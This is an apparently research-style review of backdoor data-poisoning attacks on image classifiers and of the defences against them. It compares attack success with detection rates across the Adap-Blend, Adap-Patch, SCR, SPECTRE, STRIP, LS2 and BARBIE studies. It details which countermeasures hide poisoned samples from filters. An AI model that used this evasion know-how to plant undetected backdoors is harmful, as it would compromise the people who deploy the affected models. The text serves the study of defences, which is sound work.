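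A training-data filter might well miss Eminence anyway, because five poisoned samples among 5,000 add so little variance. Tran and colleagues proved a condition that guarantees spectral signatures can separate poisoned from clean samples. With five poisoned samples, meeting it requires the two groups' averages to be about 77 standard deviations apart, compared with 14 for 150 poisoned samples.

Filters have also improved. Yang and colleagues observe that ordinary variation within a class can hide the trigger's effect. An airplane photographed from below differs from the average airplane, perhaps by more than the trigger changes an image. Their method, SCR, is designed to remove this variation from each image before looking for poison.

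The defender needs a small set of verified clean images, 30 per class in the main tests. For each suspect image, SCR finds the weighted average of same-label clean images' representations that is closest to the suspect image's own. For an airplane seen from below, most of the weight would go to clean airplanes seen from similar angles. SCR then subtracts this average from the suspect image's representation, leaving the part that the clean images can't account for, called the residual.

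A large residual may only mean that none of the 30 clean images resembles the suspect one. SCR therefore checks whether many residuals in a class point in the same direction, as they should if the images share a trigger. If this shared shift is far stronger in one class than in the others, SCR flags the images in that class that lie unusually far along it.

On CIFAR-10, SCR detected 98.6% of Adap-Blend's poisoned samples with 3.6% false alarms, and 99.8% of TaCT's with 5.9% false alarms. SCAn failed to identify the poisoned class for either attack. AGPD, which examines gradients with respect to activations, also detected 97.0% of Adap-Blend's poisoned samples, with 0.2% false alarms.

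SCR also did well against BAAT, an attack that uses a natural attribute of a picture as the trigger and keeps the labels correct. SCR found all of the poisoned samples, and SPECTRE found 97% when given the target class, even though these samples overlapped with the clean ones in a two-dimensional plot of the original representations. Such plots can fail to show a gap that a filter finds easily, yet they have been used as evidence of blending for several attacks.

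None of these tests repeats the conditions under which Adap-Blend originally escaped detection. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, the attack used 150 poisoned samples, equal to 3% of the images with the target label, and its attack success rate did not exceed 80%. Yang and colleagues included only attacks with a success rate above 80%, and on CIFAR-10 they used 500 poisoned samples, or about 9% of the images with the target label.

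They also ran Adap-Blend on Tiny ImageNet with 0.3% poison, the same overall share as in the original experiment, and SCR found 98.7% of the poisoned samples. But each Tiny ImageNet class has only 500 clean training images, so the 300 poisoned samples made up more than a third of the images with the target label. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that attacks become easier to detect as the number of poisoned samples grows, so SCR might find a smaller share of them under the original conditions.

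SCR also uses the output of the network's last convolutional block before the network averages it over image positions. The penultimate layer contains only these averages, so a poisoned sample could match clean airplanes there and still differ from them in where certain features appear. SCR's success is strong evidence that Adap-Blend leaves a usable difference late in the network, but not necessarily in the penultimate layer.

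Attackers have no proof that poisoned data can hide a backdoor from every test. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), no earlier attack, whether it poisoned the data or changed the weights, was formally guaranteed to evade all efficient detectors. The paper's own attack plants the backdoor directly in the weights.

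## Why does blending in often cost attack success?

Attackers who use poisoned data to suppress latent separation usually get a lower attack success rate (ASR). The attacks in each pair in the table share a trigger, so the difference in ASR between them comes from the steps taken against separation.

| Trigger and countermeasure | Dataset | ASR, ordinary | ASR, blended | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
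| Overlay; regularization samples and weakened training triggers | CIFAR-10 | 89.0% | 76.5% | 12.5 |
| Overlay; the same | GTSRB | 86.4% | 82.2% | 4.2 |
| Overlay; the same | Imagenette | 93.1% | 60.8% | 32.3 |
| Scattered pixels; regularization samples | CIFAR-10 | 87.7% | 73.8% | 13.9 |
| Patches; regularization samples | CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 98.8% | 1.2 |
| Four triggers; penalty in the training loss | CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 0.1 |

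The first five rows come from Qi and colleagues. Their patch comparison is well matched because both attacks use the same faint patches in training and the same opaque ones at test time, and only one adds regularization samples. Adap-Patch also did worse than a single patch on GTSRB (63.1% against 99.5%) and Imagenette (85.7% against 98.3%), but the triggers also differed in those comparisons. The last row comes from Xia and colleagues, who controlled training and did not alter the data.

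The loss in attack success ranges from almost nothing to a third of all triggered inputs. Three explanations are plausible. The attack may depend on separation itself, if a network needs a strong and distinct trigger signal to override the rest of the image. Contradictory labels may weaken the link between trigger and target, because regularization samples teach the network that a truck with the trigger is sometimes still a truck. Or the network may learn the trigger badly from a few faint examples, regardless of separation.

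### Removing separation without changing the data

Xia and colleagues' three-layer penalty is the most direct test of whether the attack depends on latent separation. With the same poisoned images and labels, the penalty made the filters far less effective but hardly changed the attack success rate.

This is good evidence that a network can lose most of its measurable separation and keep its backdoor, but it doesn't rule out a small contribution from separation. There was one poisoned sample for every ten clean ones, and the backdoors worked on 99% of triggered inputs, so the trigger signal may have been stronger than it needed to be. The same penalty might have done more damage to a weaker backdoor.

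The bound that links blending to ASR also suggests that blending need not lower the ASR, since complete blending makes the ASR equal the recall for the target class. The ordinary overlay attack had an ASR of 89.0% on a network that classified 91.7% of clean images correctly. If recall for airplanes, the target class, was near that average, complete blending would have raised the ASR by almost three percentage points.

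Successful blending therefore doesn't easily explain why Adap-Blend's attack success rate was as low as 76.5%. By the same calculation, its triggered inputs and clean airplanes were at least 0.15 apart in total variation distance, because many triggered inputs never reached the airplane region.

### More regularization samples, less success

Qi and colleagues changed the number of regularization samples in Adap-Blend and kept the poisoned samples at 150. They used the varied, weakened training triggers in every row, including the one with no regularization samples.

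| Regularization samples | ASR | Poisoned samples removed by SPECTRE | ASR after SPECTRE and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 250 | 70.4% | 0% | 68.5% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 350 | 60.9% | 0% | 68.7% |
| 400 | 58.0% | 0% | 64.0% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

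As the number of regularization samples rises to 150, attack success and detectability both fall, which either the loss of latent separation or contradictory labels could explain. Beyond 200 samples, SPECTRE detects nothing, yet the attack success rate drops another 18 points. Contradictory labels explain this further drop more easily, since each added sample is another triggered image that keeps its original label.

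But the elimination rate can't fall below zero, and SPECTRE probably filtered the wrong class in these runs, so separation within the airplane class may have kept shrinking without showing up in the table.

The last column shows roughly how noisy the ASR is. With 200 or more regularization samples, SPECTRE removed no poisoned samples, so the retrained networks learned from nearly the same data as the originals. Their success rates still differed from the originals' by 2 to 8 points, in both directions. Some of this could come from regularization samples that SPECTRE removed, but most of it is probably ordinary variation between runs. Such variation could explain the 4-point loss on GTSRB, but the decline across the whole table is much too large for that.

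### Lower success without lower separation

Qi and colleagues also tested Adap-Blend's regularization samples and its varied, weakened training triggers separately, always with 150 poisoned samples.

| Training trigger | Regularization samples | ASR | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at test time | No | 89.0% | 96.4% |
| Varied and weakened | No | 89.0% | 67.3% |
| Same as at test time | Yes | 52.1% | 28.0% |
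| Varied and weakened | Yes | 76.5% | 6.9% |

The version with regularization samples and an unchanged trigger had the lowest ASR, 52.1%, even though SPECTRE removed four times as many of its poisoned samples as it did from the full Adap-Blend attack. If the attack depended on separation, the least separated network should have had the lowest ASR. Varying and weakening the trigger during training raised this version's ASR by 24 points and cut its elimination rate by 21. Without regularization samples, the same change made the poisoned samples harder to find and did not lower the ASR.

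Contradictory labels explain the 52.1% quite well. When equal numbers of samples carry each label, a trigger that is no stronger at test time than in training should work about half the time. One matching number is weak evidence, but if the attack depended on separation, there would be no reason to expect a value near one half.

Changing only the test-time trigger can also greatly affect the attack success rate. For Adap-Patch, Qi and colleagues got 97.5% with two opaque patches, 59.7% with two at reduced opacity and 25.6% with a single patch. The poisoned training samples stayed the same, so their separation could not have caused these differences.

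Stronger triggers were easier to catch with a different defence, STRIP, which superimposes other images on an input and flags it if the prediction hardly changes. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, STRIP caught 99.0% of the inputs with two opaque patches and 5.3% of those with one patch. An attacker can therefore give up some success to avoid detection at test time without changing the training data.

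An attack can also be both better hidden and more successful in one architecture than in another. Adap-Patch had an ASR of 96.4% in MobileNet-V2, where spectral signatures found almost none of its poisoned samples, but only 63.6% in VGG-16, where they found more than half.

### When contradictory labels do little harm

Triggered images with correct labels don't always lower the attack success rate. Qi and colleagues tested TaCT, whose trigger works for only one source class, with as many correctly labelled triggered images as poisoned ones. Its success rate stayed between 93.9% and 96.9%, but the SPECTRE defence removed every poisoned sample.

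TaCT's labels conflict only if the network uses the trigger alone, whereas Adap-Blend's labels conflict within every class. The drop in attack success seems to come from conflicts that the network can't resolve using the rest of the image.

The strength of the trigger also helps explain why regularization samples can lower an overlay's ASR by 13 points and a patch's by only one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clean truck's truck score exceeds its airplane score by a normally distributed margin with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. A trigger that adds 20 to the airplane score succeeds on nearly every truck, and one that adds 13.7 succeeds on 89%. If regularization samples weaken both triggers by a quarter, success falls to 95% for the stronger one and 54% for the weaker. ASR can therefore stay high even when a trigger has lost considerable signal.

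*TED-LaST* independently tests the two ingredients, with poisoned samples making up 1% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, a small square trigger had an ASR of 99.8% alone and 100% with an equal number of correctly labelled triggered images. An overlay that showed only half of its pieces in each training image also reached 100%. Combining this partial overlay with correctly labelled triggered images lowered the ASR to 69.7%. The same combination reached 100% on GTSRB and 87.0% on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

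The square and the overlay are different triggers, so these figures don't show how correctly labelled images would affect a complete overlay. They do show that such images can be harmless with one trigger but reduce attack success with another. They also give another example of attack success differing without a matching difference in separation. SCAn had the same F1 score, 64.8%, for the square with correctly labelled images and for the combined overlay attack, although their success rates were 30 points apart.

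### Too few examples

The number of poisoned samples affects the attack success rate (ASR) even when nobody tries to hide them. Qi and colleagues ran both overlay attacks with 50, 100 and 150 poisoned samples, and Adap-Blend had an equal number of regularization samples each time.

| Poisoned samples | Ordinary overlay, ASR | Adap-Blend, ASR | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69.7% | 18.1% | 51.6 |
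| 100 | 81.4% | 58.2% | 23.2 |
| 150 | 89.0% | 76.5% | 12.5 |

With 300 poisoned samples, the ordinary overlay reached 95.3% attack success. So Adap-Blend's loss looks larger, at about 19 points, if both attackers can alter the same total number of images.

The ordinary attack with 50 samples succeeded less often than Adap-Blend with 150, yet SPECTRE still removed 84% of the ordinary attack's samples. A shortage of examples therefore lowers success without hiding the poison. Regularization also lowers success much more when examples are scarce, because a network that has barely learned the trigger from 50 examples loses most of what it learned when another 50 contradict them.

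This interaction probably explains part of the large loss on Imagenette. Its training set has only about 9,500 photographs, so a poisoning rate of 0.3% means fewer than 30 poisoned samples. Qi and colleagues also found their usual overlay picture too weak on this dataset and replaced it with random noise in both attacks.

In the test of Adap-Blend's components, however, fainter training triggers did not reduce attack success, because the attacker used the full trigger at test time. The ordinary overlay and the weakened version without regularization samples both succeeded 89.0% of the time.

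### Replications disagree

Tajalli and colleagues reran the attacks in October 2026 on ResNet-18, a larger network than the original experiment's. Their ordinary patch differs from Adap-Patch's trigger, so only the two overlay columns are closely matched.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Overlay | Adap-Blend | Patch | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 94.8% | 87.9% | 100% | 92.2% |
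| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 99.8% | 53.9% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 99.8% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 99.7% | 90.6% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.3% | 84.2% | 81.6% | 94.0% | 0.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5% | 99.4% | 96.4% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Imagenette | 0.3% | 73.5% | 54.4% | 86.7% | 0.6% |
| Imagenette | 5% | 98.9% | 94.9% | 100% | 20.2% |

At the lower poisoning rate, Adap-Blend lowered attack success by 3 to 19 points, roughly in line with the original results. Adap-Patch worked on CIFAR-10 but failed almost completely on the other three datasets, where the network apparently never learned its faint patches. On Imagenette, Qi and colleagues had reached 85.7% success by making the patches fully opaque and raising the poisoning rate to 1%.

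More poison helped both attacks on three of the datasets but hurt them on CIFAR-10. Contradictory labels might explain the CIFAR-10 result, which a shortage of examples can't. Many regularization samples could have taught the network to recognise each class despite the trigger, though nobody has tested this explanation. With as many regularization samples as poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of 5% would put about 250 regularization samples in each CIFAR-10 class, but about 50 in each Imagenette class and 25 in each class of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

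Another replication casts doubt on the low figure. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), which compares a new attack with older ones, reports an ASR of 95.4% for Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10 at the same 5% poisoning rate. Its network classified 87.8% of clean images correctly, against 94.0% for Tajalli and colleagues' network, so the training must have differed. Differences in the share of regularization samples or the strength of the trigger could also produce the gap in ASR. How much attack success Adap-Blend loses evidently depends on more than the poisoning rate.

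Tajalli and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 also contradict the idea that separation makes the attack succeed. When they raised the poisoning rate from 0.3% to 5%, Adap-Patch's silhouette score rose from 0.050 to 0.254 while its ASR fell from 92.2% to 30.1%. Adap-Blend's score also rose while its ASR fell. More poison raised the ordinary patch's score too, so the increase in separation may have little to do with the drop in ASR, but more separation clearly didn't bring more success.

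Their other measure, a sliced Wasserstein distance, gives the opposite impression. For Adap-Patch, it fell from 1.91 to 0.77 as the ASR dropped. They calculate the silhouette score from poisoned training samples but the Wasserstein distance from triggered test inputs, and a trigger that fails tends to leave a test input close to where it would have been without the trigger.

A small distance can mean that the backdoor barely works. BppAttack hides its trigger by slightly coarsening an image's colours. On Imagenette, its distance score was 0.04 when the attack succeeded on 1.0% of triggered inputs and 1.34 when it succeeded on 73.6%.

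Failed attacks don't account for all low scores, though. Tajalli and colleagues reranked the attacks after excluding every run with an ASR below 80%, and Adap-Patch still had the smallest footprint in the latent space. Only one of its runs, on CIFAR-10 with 0.3% poison, met that threshold.

### A feature-matching attack with a doubtful baseline

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* appears to show a much larger loss from blending in. Its feature-matching attack had an ASR of 80.8% and a clean accuracy of 75.6% on CIFAR-10, while an ordinary patch on the same kind of network reached 99.9% and 90.5%.

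The comparison is unfair because the ordinary attacks were trained for 200 epochs, while the feature-matching optimisation ran for only ten. Short training could explain much of the lost accuracy. Another attack in the same appendix, which also ran for ten epochs but did not match features, had a clean accuracy of 88.2% on a larger network. The same type of network reached 94.5% after full training with the defence. The ten-epoch attack without feature matching still had an ASR of 99.99%, so short training is a less convincing explanation for the feature-matching attack's lower ASR.

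The attack's objective is a better explanation. Like DEFEAT's penalty, it compares each triggered image with its trigger-free version, which works against the source-side gap that a backdoor needs. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much blending in with the target class lowers attack success.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could isolate the effect of separation by training pairs of networks on the same poisoned images, with the same labels, trigger, architecture and random seeds, and penalising separation in only one network of each pair. Xia and colleagues' experiment came close to this but used many poisoned samples. Repeating it with only 150 samples and a faint overlay as the trigger would make any drop in attack success more likely to show.

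The reverse test would train on Adap-Blend's data with an added loss term that pushes poisoned samples away from clean airplanes. If the attack depends on separation, the ASR should rise from 76.5% back towards 89%. If the contradictory labels caused the drop, the ASR should stay near 76.5%, since the network would still have to fit them.

A test of contradictory labels would keep the numbers of poisoned and regularization samples fixed and change only which images receive which label. In one version, both labels would occur at random within every class, as in Adap-Blend. In the other, all poisoned samples would come from half of the source classes and all regularization samples from the other half, so the network could resolve the conflict from the image's content. Comparing the ASR on the classes that supply poisoned samples in both versions would show how much the unresolved conflict lowers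 it. A separate series without regularization samples could measure how hard the trigger is to learn by varying the number of poisoned samples and the trigger's opacity.

A detector trained on known poisoned samples would avoid SPECTRE's problem of filtering the wrong class. Measuring the average gap between the target class's score and the next highest score would reveal a weaker signal even when the attack success rate stays near 100%. Each setting would also need many more than three runs, because Adap-Blend's success rate moved by up to 8 points between trainings on nearly identical data.

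## Are blended samples indistinguishable, or only hidden from certain tests?

Researchers have called poisoned and clean samples indistinguishable because the two groups overlap in a plot or because a filter fails to separate them. These results support a weaker claim than the one Qi and colleagues make, which is that attackers who control training have already made the samples "completely indistinguishable in the latent space". It is much harder to defeat a classifier trained on samples labeled as poisoned or clean, and harder still to make the two distributions identical.

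### Four standards

Overlap in a plot is the easiest standard to meet. Researchers usually make the plot with t-SNE, which tries to keep close neighbours in the latent space close in two dimensions. The latent space has 64 or more dimensions, so the plot loses a lot of information. Suppose clean samples lie at (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and poisoned ones at (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The two groups overlap completely in a plot of the first two coordinates, although the third coordinate separates them.

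A filter such as SPECTRE uses many more dimensions, but it runs without labels for which samples are poisoned. It must estimate which class to search and in which direction, and an error in either can leave all the poisoned samples in the dataset. Against the ordinary overlay attack on GTSRB, SPECTRE missed every poisoned sample, while activation clustering removed 84.8% of them. Against the same attack on Imagenette, activation clustering removed none and SPECTRE removed all. One filter's failure therefore doesn't prove that poisoned and clean samples are blended, because another filter may still separate them.

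A researcher who planted the poison knows which samples are poisoned, and can train a classifier to recognise them from their representations. If the classifier does no better than chance on samples it has never seen, any remaining difference is one this type of classifier can't learn. A linear classifier, for example, can't use a difference in spread alone.

The strictest standard of indistinguishability is identical distributions, meaning a total variation distance of zero. Experiments can show that two distributions differ but can't confirm that they are identical, because a finite number of samples can't rule out a small difference.

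The table applies these standards to the main attacks described so far.

| Attack | Best evidence of blending | Evidence of a remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch | Overlap in plots; four filters fail on CIFAR-10 | A linear classifier finds a difference; spectral signatures beats chance |
| Adversarial embedding | Activation clustering and spectral signatures fail | On GTSRB, poisoned images have less extreme outlier scores than clean ones |
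| Wasserstein Backdoor | Overlap in plots; activation clustering fails | Distance to clean samples is at least three times that between clean subsets |
| Penalty at three layers | Three filters fail | Distance to clean samples is larger than that between clean sets |

All of these attacks get past filters, but none has clearly met a stricter standard. Tan and Shokri come closest to testing for it, because the discriminator in adversarial embedding is a classifier trained on the true labels. But the discriminator learns at the same time as the network trained to defeat it, so it may fail only because it has not kept up with that network. A fairer test would freeze the finished network and train a classifier from scratch.

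### A classifier that knows the answers

Qi and colleagues trained a support vector machine on a finished network. This classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates two labelled groups, and they plotted each sample's distance from that boundary. The poisoned and clean samples were much closer together for Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch than for the ordinary attacks, but the two groups still differed.

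Part of the difference could come from the method, which, as described, measures distances for the same samples used to fit the boundary. This exaggerates any gap. Suppose 150 poisoned and 5,000 clean samples come from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 64 independent directions. The averages of the two groups would still differ by about √(64/150 + 64/5,000), or 0.66, by chance. A boundary perpendicular to the line between those averages would therefore show a false gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. In a network with 512 latent dimensions, the false gap would be almost 1.9 standard deviations. Fitting the boundary to half of the samples and measuring the other half would avoid the problem.

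The spectral signatures filter gives better evidence that the difference is real. It does not use the true labels, yet it removed two to three times as many of the two attacks' poisoned samples as random removal would have.

Le and colleagues found most of the triggered inputs once they checked distances as well as ranks, so TED's difficulties with both attacks don't show that triggered and clean samples are indistinguishable either.

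### Poisoned samples and triggered inputs

Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch use stronger triggers at test time than in training, so their triggered test inputs may be separable from clean target-class samples in latent space even if their poisoned training samples are not. The filters, silhouette scores and plots cover only the training samples.

Qi and colleagues' results with STRIP suggest the two populations can differ greatly. STRIP flags an image if the network still predicts one class with high confidence when other images are superimposed on it. Qi and colleagues applied it to both populations, at thresholds that discarded about 10% of the clean images.

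| Attack | Poisoned training samples removed | Triggered test inputs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 21.3% | 99.9% |
| Ordinary overlay | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| Adap-Blend | 0.7% | 7.4% |

Adap-Patch's countermeasures hid most of its poisoned training samples from STRIP but almost none of its test inputs. Each training sample carries a single faint patch, which survives poorly when STRIP mixes the image with others, while the two opaque patches on a test input survive well. A company that used STRIP only to filter its training data would therefore miss most of the poison, but it could catch nearly every attack by running the same test on incoming images.

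Adap-Blend almost completely evaded STRIP, which removed 0.7% of the poisoned samples, or about one of the 150 in each run. It would have removed about 15 if they had behaved like clean samples, which suggests that the two groups differed. Predictions for the poisoned samples were less stable than for clean images when each was mixed with other images. That difference wouldn't help a defender much, because many clean images have unstable predictions too.

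These results suggest, but do not prove, that Adap-Patch's triggered inputs are separated from clean airplanes in the latent space. A trigger strong enough to survive mixing probably also pushes the airplane score unusually high, and a higher score requires a different representation. But STRIP mixes images at the pixel level and measures only the model's outputs, not the representation of the original image. A triggered truck and a clean airplane could have the same penultimate representation and still respond differently once a frog is laid over them, because the patch and the airplane's wings are not equally easy to obscure.

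By the same calculation as for the earlier attacks, Adap-Patch's attack success rate implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.06 between its triggered inputs and clean airplanes, but the distance could be far larger. Measuring it would require training a classifier to separate the representations of triggered test inputs from those of clean test airplanes.

### Changing the labels to bring the poison out

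Several defences try to recover the separation that these attacks suppress. A defence that trains a new network may create a difference that the original network did not have, so its success is weaker evidence of separation in the original network than the success of a defence that inspects that network directly.

Label smoothing is a common training technique that shifts a little of each label's probability to the other classes. With ten classes and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target for an airplane is 91% airplane and 1% for each other class. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the airplane score rises further above the others, but with smoothed labels, it is lowest when the airplane score exceeds each other score by ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5. Label smoothing therefore tends to pull each class into a tighter cluster.

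In *LS2*, Peng, Yang and colleagues tested whether smoothing helps filters find Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. They also developed a version, called LS2, that sets each sample's smoothing rate according to how quickly the network learns it. They measure learning speed by the margin, the score of the labelled class minus the highest other score, averaged over training epochs. Poisoned truck images labelled "airplane" tend to have lower averages than clean airplane images because their content contradicts the label. After ten epochs, LS2 converts the averages into smoothing rates between 0 and 0.2, with higher rates for samples learned quickly, and training continues with the smoothed labels.

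The table shows the share of poisoned samples that each filter removed on CIFAR-10, with 150 poisoned samples.

| Filter | Attack | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | LS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Adap-Blend | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Activation clustering | Adap-Patch | 0.7% | 1.3% | 7.3% |
| Spectral signatures | Adap-Blend | 0.7% | 33.3% | 72.7% |
| Spectral signatures | Adap-Patch | 5.3% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
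| SCAn | Adap-Blend | 11.3% | 13.3% | 72.7% |
| SCAn | Adap-Patch | 6.0% | 32.0% | 54.7% |
| SPECTRE | Adap-Blend | 2.6% | 66.7% | 82.0% |
| SPECTRE | Adap-Patch | 4.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% |

After SPECTRE with LS2 and retraining, the attacks succeeded about 2.5% of the time, down from over 70%.

LS2 may have created some of this separation. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues randomly split each class in half and gave the halves different smoothing rates. A plot of the representations showed two visible groups in each class with rates of 0.1 and 0.4, and a wider split with 0.1 and 0.7. The halves otherwise differed only by chance, so the unequal labels produced the groups. LS2 also gives unequal labels to samples of the same class, with lower rates on average for the poisoned ones.

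The difference in learning speed existed before LS2 changed any rates, though. A network computes the margin from the representation, so if poisoned samples have lower margins than clean airplanes at some epoch, their representations must differ at that epoch. They need not differ once training is finished, when the poisoned samples may have reached similar margins.

Plain label smoothing gives every sample the same smoothing rate, so unequal labels can't explain why it raised SPECTRE's removal rate from 2.6% to 66.7%. A plausible explanation is that clean airplane samples vary less under smoothing, so a trigger signal of the same size stands out more. Because smoothing requires training a new network, the result doesn't show whether SPECTRE missed a difference in the ordinary one. However, a poison-only attacker can't choose the victim's loss, so poisoned samples that blend in under ordinary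 labels but stand out under label smoothing, a common alternative, stay hidden only if the victim trains in the expected way.

Label smoothing can also conceal poisoned samples. SIG adds a faint wave pattern to correctly labelled images. Filtering with SPECTRE reduced its success rate to 0.5% after ordinary training or LS2, but the rate was still 73.3% with label smoothing. Peng and colleagues designed a variant of SIG to evade LS2, with the wave pattern on only half of each training image. SPECTRE found 46.7% of the poisoned samples after ordinary training, 12.7% with label smoothing and 60.0% with LS2. The variant was partly concealed, but it succeeded only 41.7% of the time before any defence.

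### Copying the trigger's similarity into the latent space

*LFPD* (Guo, Demontis and colleagues, 2024) relies on the fact that images with the same trigger share some pixels. The method finds the ten clearest corners in each image, which are points where the brightness changes sharply in more than one direction, and compares the small squares of pixels around them. A corner in one image matches its closest candidate in another if the difference between their squares is less than half the difference for the second-closest candidate. Two images count as more similar when more of their corners match.

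The similarity then enters the training loss. For each pair of images *i* and *j*, the method adds

β · *s*ᵢⱼ · ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖,

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two images and *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are their representations. The term pulls similar images together in the latent space. To avoid merging dogs with cats, LFPD sets *s*ᵢⱼ to zero unless it exceeds the highest similarity found between verified clean images of different classes. After training, it fits a Gaussian distribution to the representations of clean images in each class and flags training samples that lie in unlikely places.

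On CIFAR-10, LFPD found every poisoned sample of Adap-Blend with no false alarms, and every poisoned sample of Adap-Patch with 0.2% false alarms. To choose the threshold that best balanced detections and false alarms, Guo and colleagues had to know which samples were poisoned, which a real defender would not. Still, no threshold can produce results this good unless the outlier scores of poisoned and clean samples hardly overlap.

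This separation is largely a product of the new loss. When Guo and colleagues raised β from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.5, the poisoned samples moved farther from the clean ones each time. LFPD reverses adversarial embedding, in which an attacker who controls training adds a term to remove a difference from the latent space, by having the defender control training and add a term that creates one. Triggered and clean images always differ in their pixels, so LFPD's success is not evidence that Adap-Blend leaves a latent gap in an ordinary network.

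Poisoned samples may also differ in their effects on training. *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* describes a detector that traces each sample's influence on the network's parameters. Silhouette scores were on average 122% higher for influence than for representations. This is compatible with complete blending in the penultimate layer. Two samples with the same label and penultimate representation produce the same gradient for the final layer's weights, because that gradient depends only on the label and the representation. They can still produce different gradients for earlier layers, where their activations differ.

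### Inspecting a finished network without retraining

*BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a downloaded model contains a backdoor. It uses a relative competition score, which measures how easily one representation overrides another. For example, the score for an airplane against a truck is the smallest share of the airplane's middle-layer representation that must be replaced with the truck's for the network to answer "truck". A high score means that the airplane's representation is hard to override.

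In a benign network, two classes had average scores of 0.52 and 0.44. When the researchers used triggered inputs to represent the target class, the average was 0.65 for an ordinary patch and 0.35 for Adap-Patch. An ordinary trigger dominates other content, while Adap-Patch's trigger is overridden more easily than clean content normally is. Regularization samples may explain Adap-Patch's low score, since they train the network to let other content override the trigger. BARBIE flags both unusually high and unusually low values.

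A defender who has only the model has no triggered inputs to measure, so BARBIE constructs representations by optimisation. One set makes the later layers predict a given class as strongly as possible. A second set does the same while suppressing all other classes, which should amplify the backdoor's contribution. BARBIE computes the scores between the two sets, along with statistics such as their average and spread, and flags a model if any of these values falls outside the range seen in known benign models.

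BARBIE detected 99.6% to 100% of the networks backdoored with Adap-Patch or Adap-Blend on four datasets. It wrongly flagged 0.29% to 3.65% of benign networks. Zhang and colleagues report that BARBIE also resists an attack that trains the network to make latent representations similar.

No retraining took place, so the anomaly was already in the finished network. But the anomaly is a difference between that network and others, and BARBIE does not measure latent separation, which is a difference between two groups of inputs within the same network. The layers after the middle layer may process representations unusually even if triggered trucks and clean airplanes end up together in the penultimate layer. Some unusual processing is likely in a network that has to bring them together.

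BARBIE can also fail badly. *Checkerboard* (2026) presents an attack that poisons a small number of images without changing their labels. On CIFAR-10, BARBIE flagged only 2% of the networks backdoored with this attack, compared with 7.3% of benign networks. The target class had an average score of 0.51, well within the normal range. BARBIE's results don't prove that Checkerboard's triggered inputs blend in with the target class or that Adap-Patch's stand out from it.

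### What is left after removing a class's normal features

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) starts from an older detector called MMBD. For each class, MMBD searches for the input that makes the network favour that class by the widest margin. A trigger should allow an unusually wide margin for the target class. But some clean classes have such distinctive features that their margins are just as wide.

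Their solution, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), makes the search avoid a class's normal features. To see why this helps, suppose a linear classifier learns the weights (0, 4, 0) for a clean class, all from its normal features, and (3, 0, 1) for the target class, where the 3 comes from normal features and the 1 from the trigger. Among inputs of length 1, the highest possible score is 4 for the clean class and √10, or about 3.2, for the target class, so the clean class wrongly looks more suspicious. If the input must be perpendicular to each class's normal features, the highest scores are 0 for the clean class and 1 for the target class.

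In a deep network, CSO uses ten clean images per class to identify which features in the last convolutional layer matter for that class. As the detector searches for an input that the network assigns to the class by a wide margin, CSO penalises inputs whose features point in a similar direction to the clean class features. The combined detector flags the class if, despite this penalty, the search reaches an unusually wide margin.

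Yang and colleagues trained ten networks with adversarial embedding and ran each detector five times on each network, with different random starting points. MMBD alone detected the backdoor and its target class in none of the 50 runs. MMBD with CSO did so in 40% of runs, with false alarms in 4% of runs on clean networks. On ten networks backdoored with Adap-Blend, MMBD with CSO succeeded in 98% of runs. Adding CSO also raised detection from 4% to 60% for DRUPE, which attacks networks pretrained without labels and disperses poisoned samples among clean ones.

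The researchers also tried to defeat CSO with a trigger made of the target class's own features. They blended random pieces of a dog's face into other pictures and labelled the results "dog". At the strongest setting, the features of triggered images had an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with those of clean dog images, compared with 0.67 among the clean images. The detector still succeeded in 90% of runs, so two groups can have nearly the same average similarity and differ in ways that a detector can use.

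The result for adversarial embedding is the best evidence that a loss designed to blend the groups can leave a trace in the finished network, because CSO does not change the network's weights. Yang and colleagues did not report how well poisoned and clean samples mixed in their ten networks, so incomplete blending could account for some of the detections. Like SCR, CSO examines the last convolutional layer, so some of the difference it finds may disappear by the penultimate layer. The 60% of runs that failed do not prove blending, since the search depends on its starting point and may have missed the backdoor.

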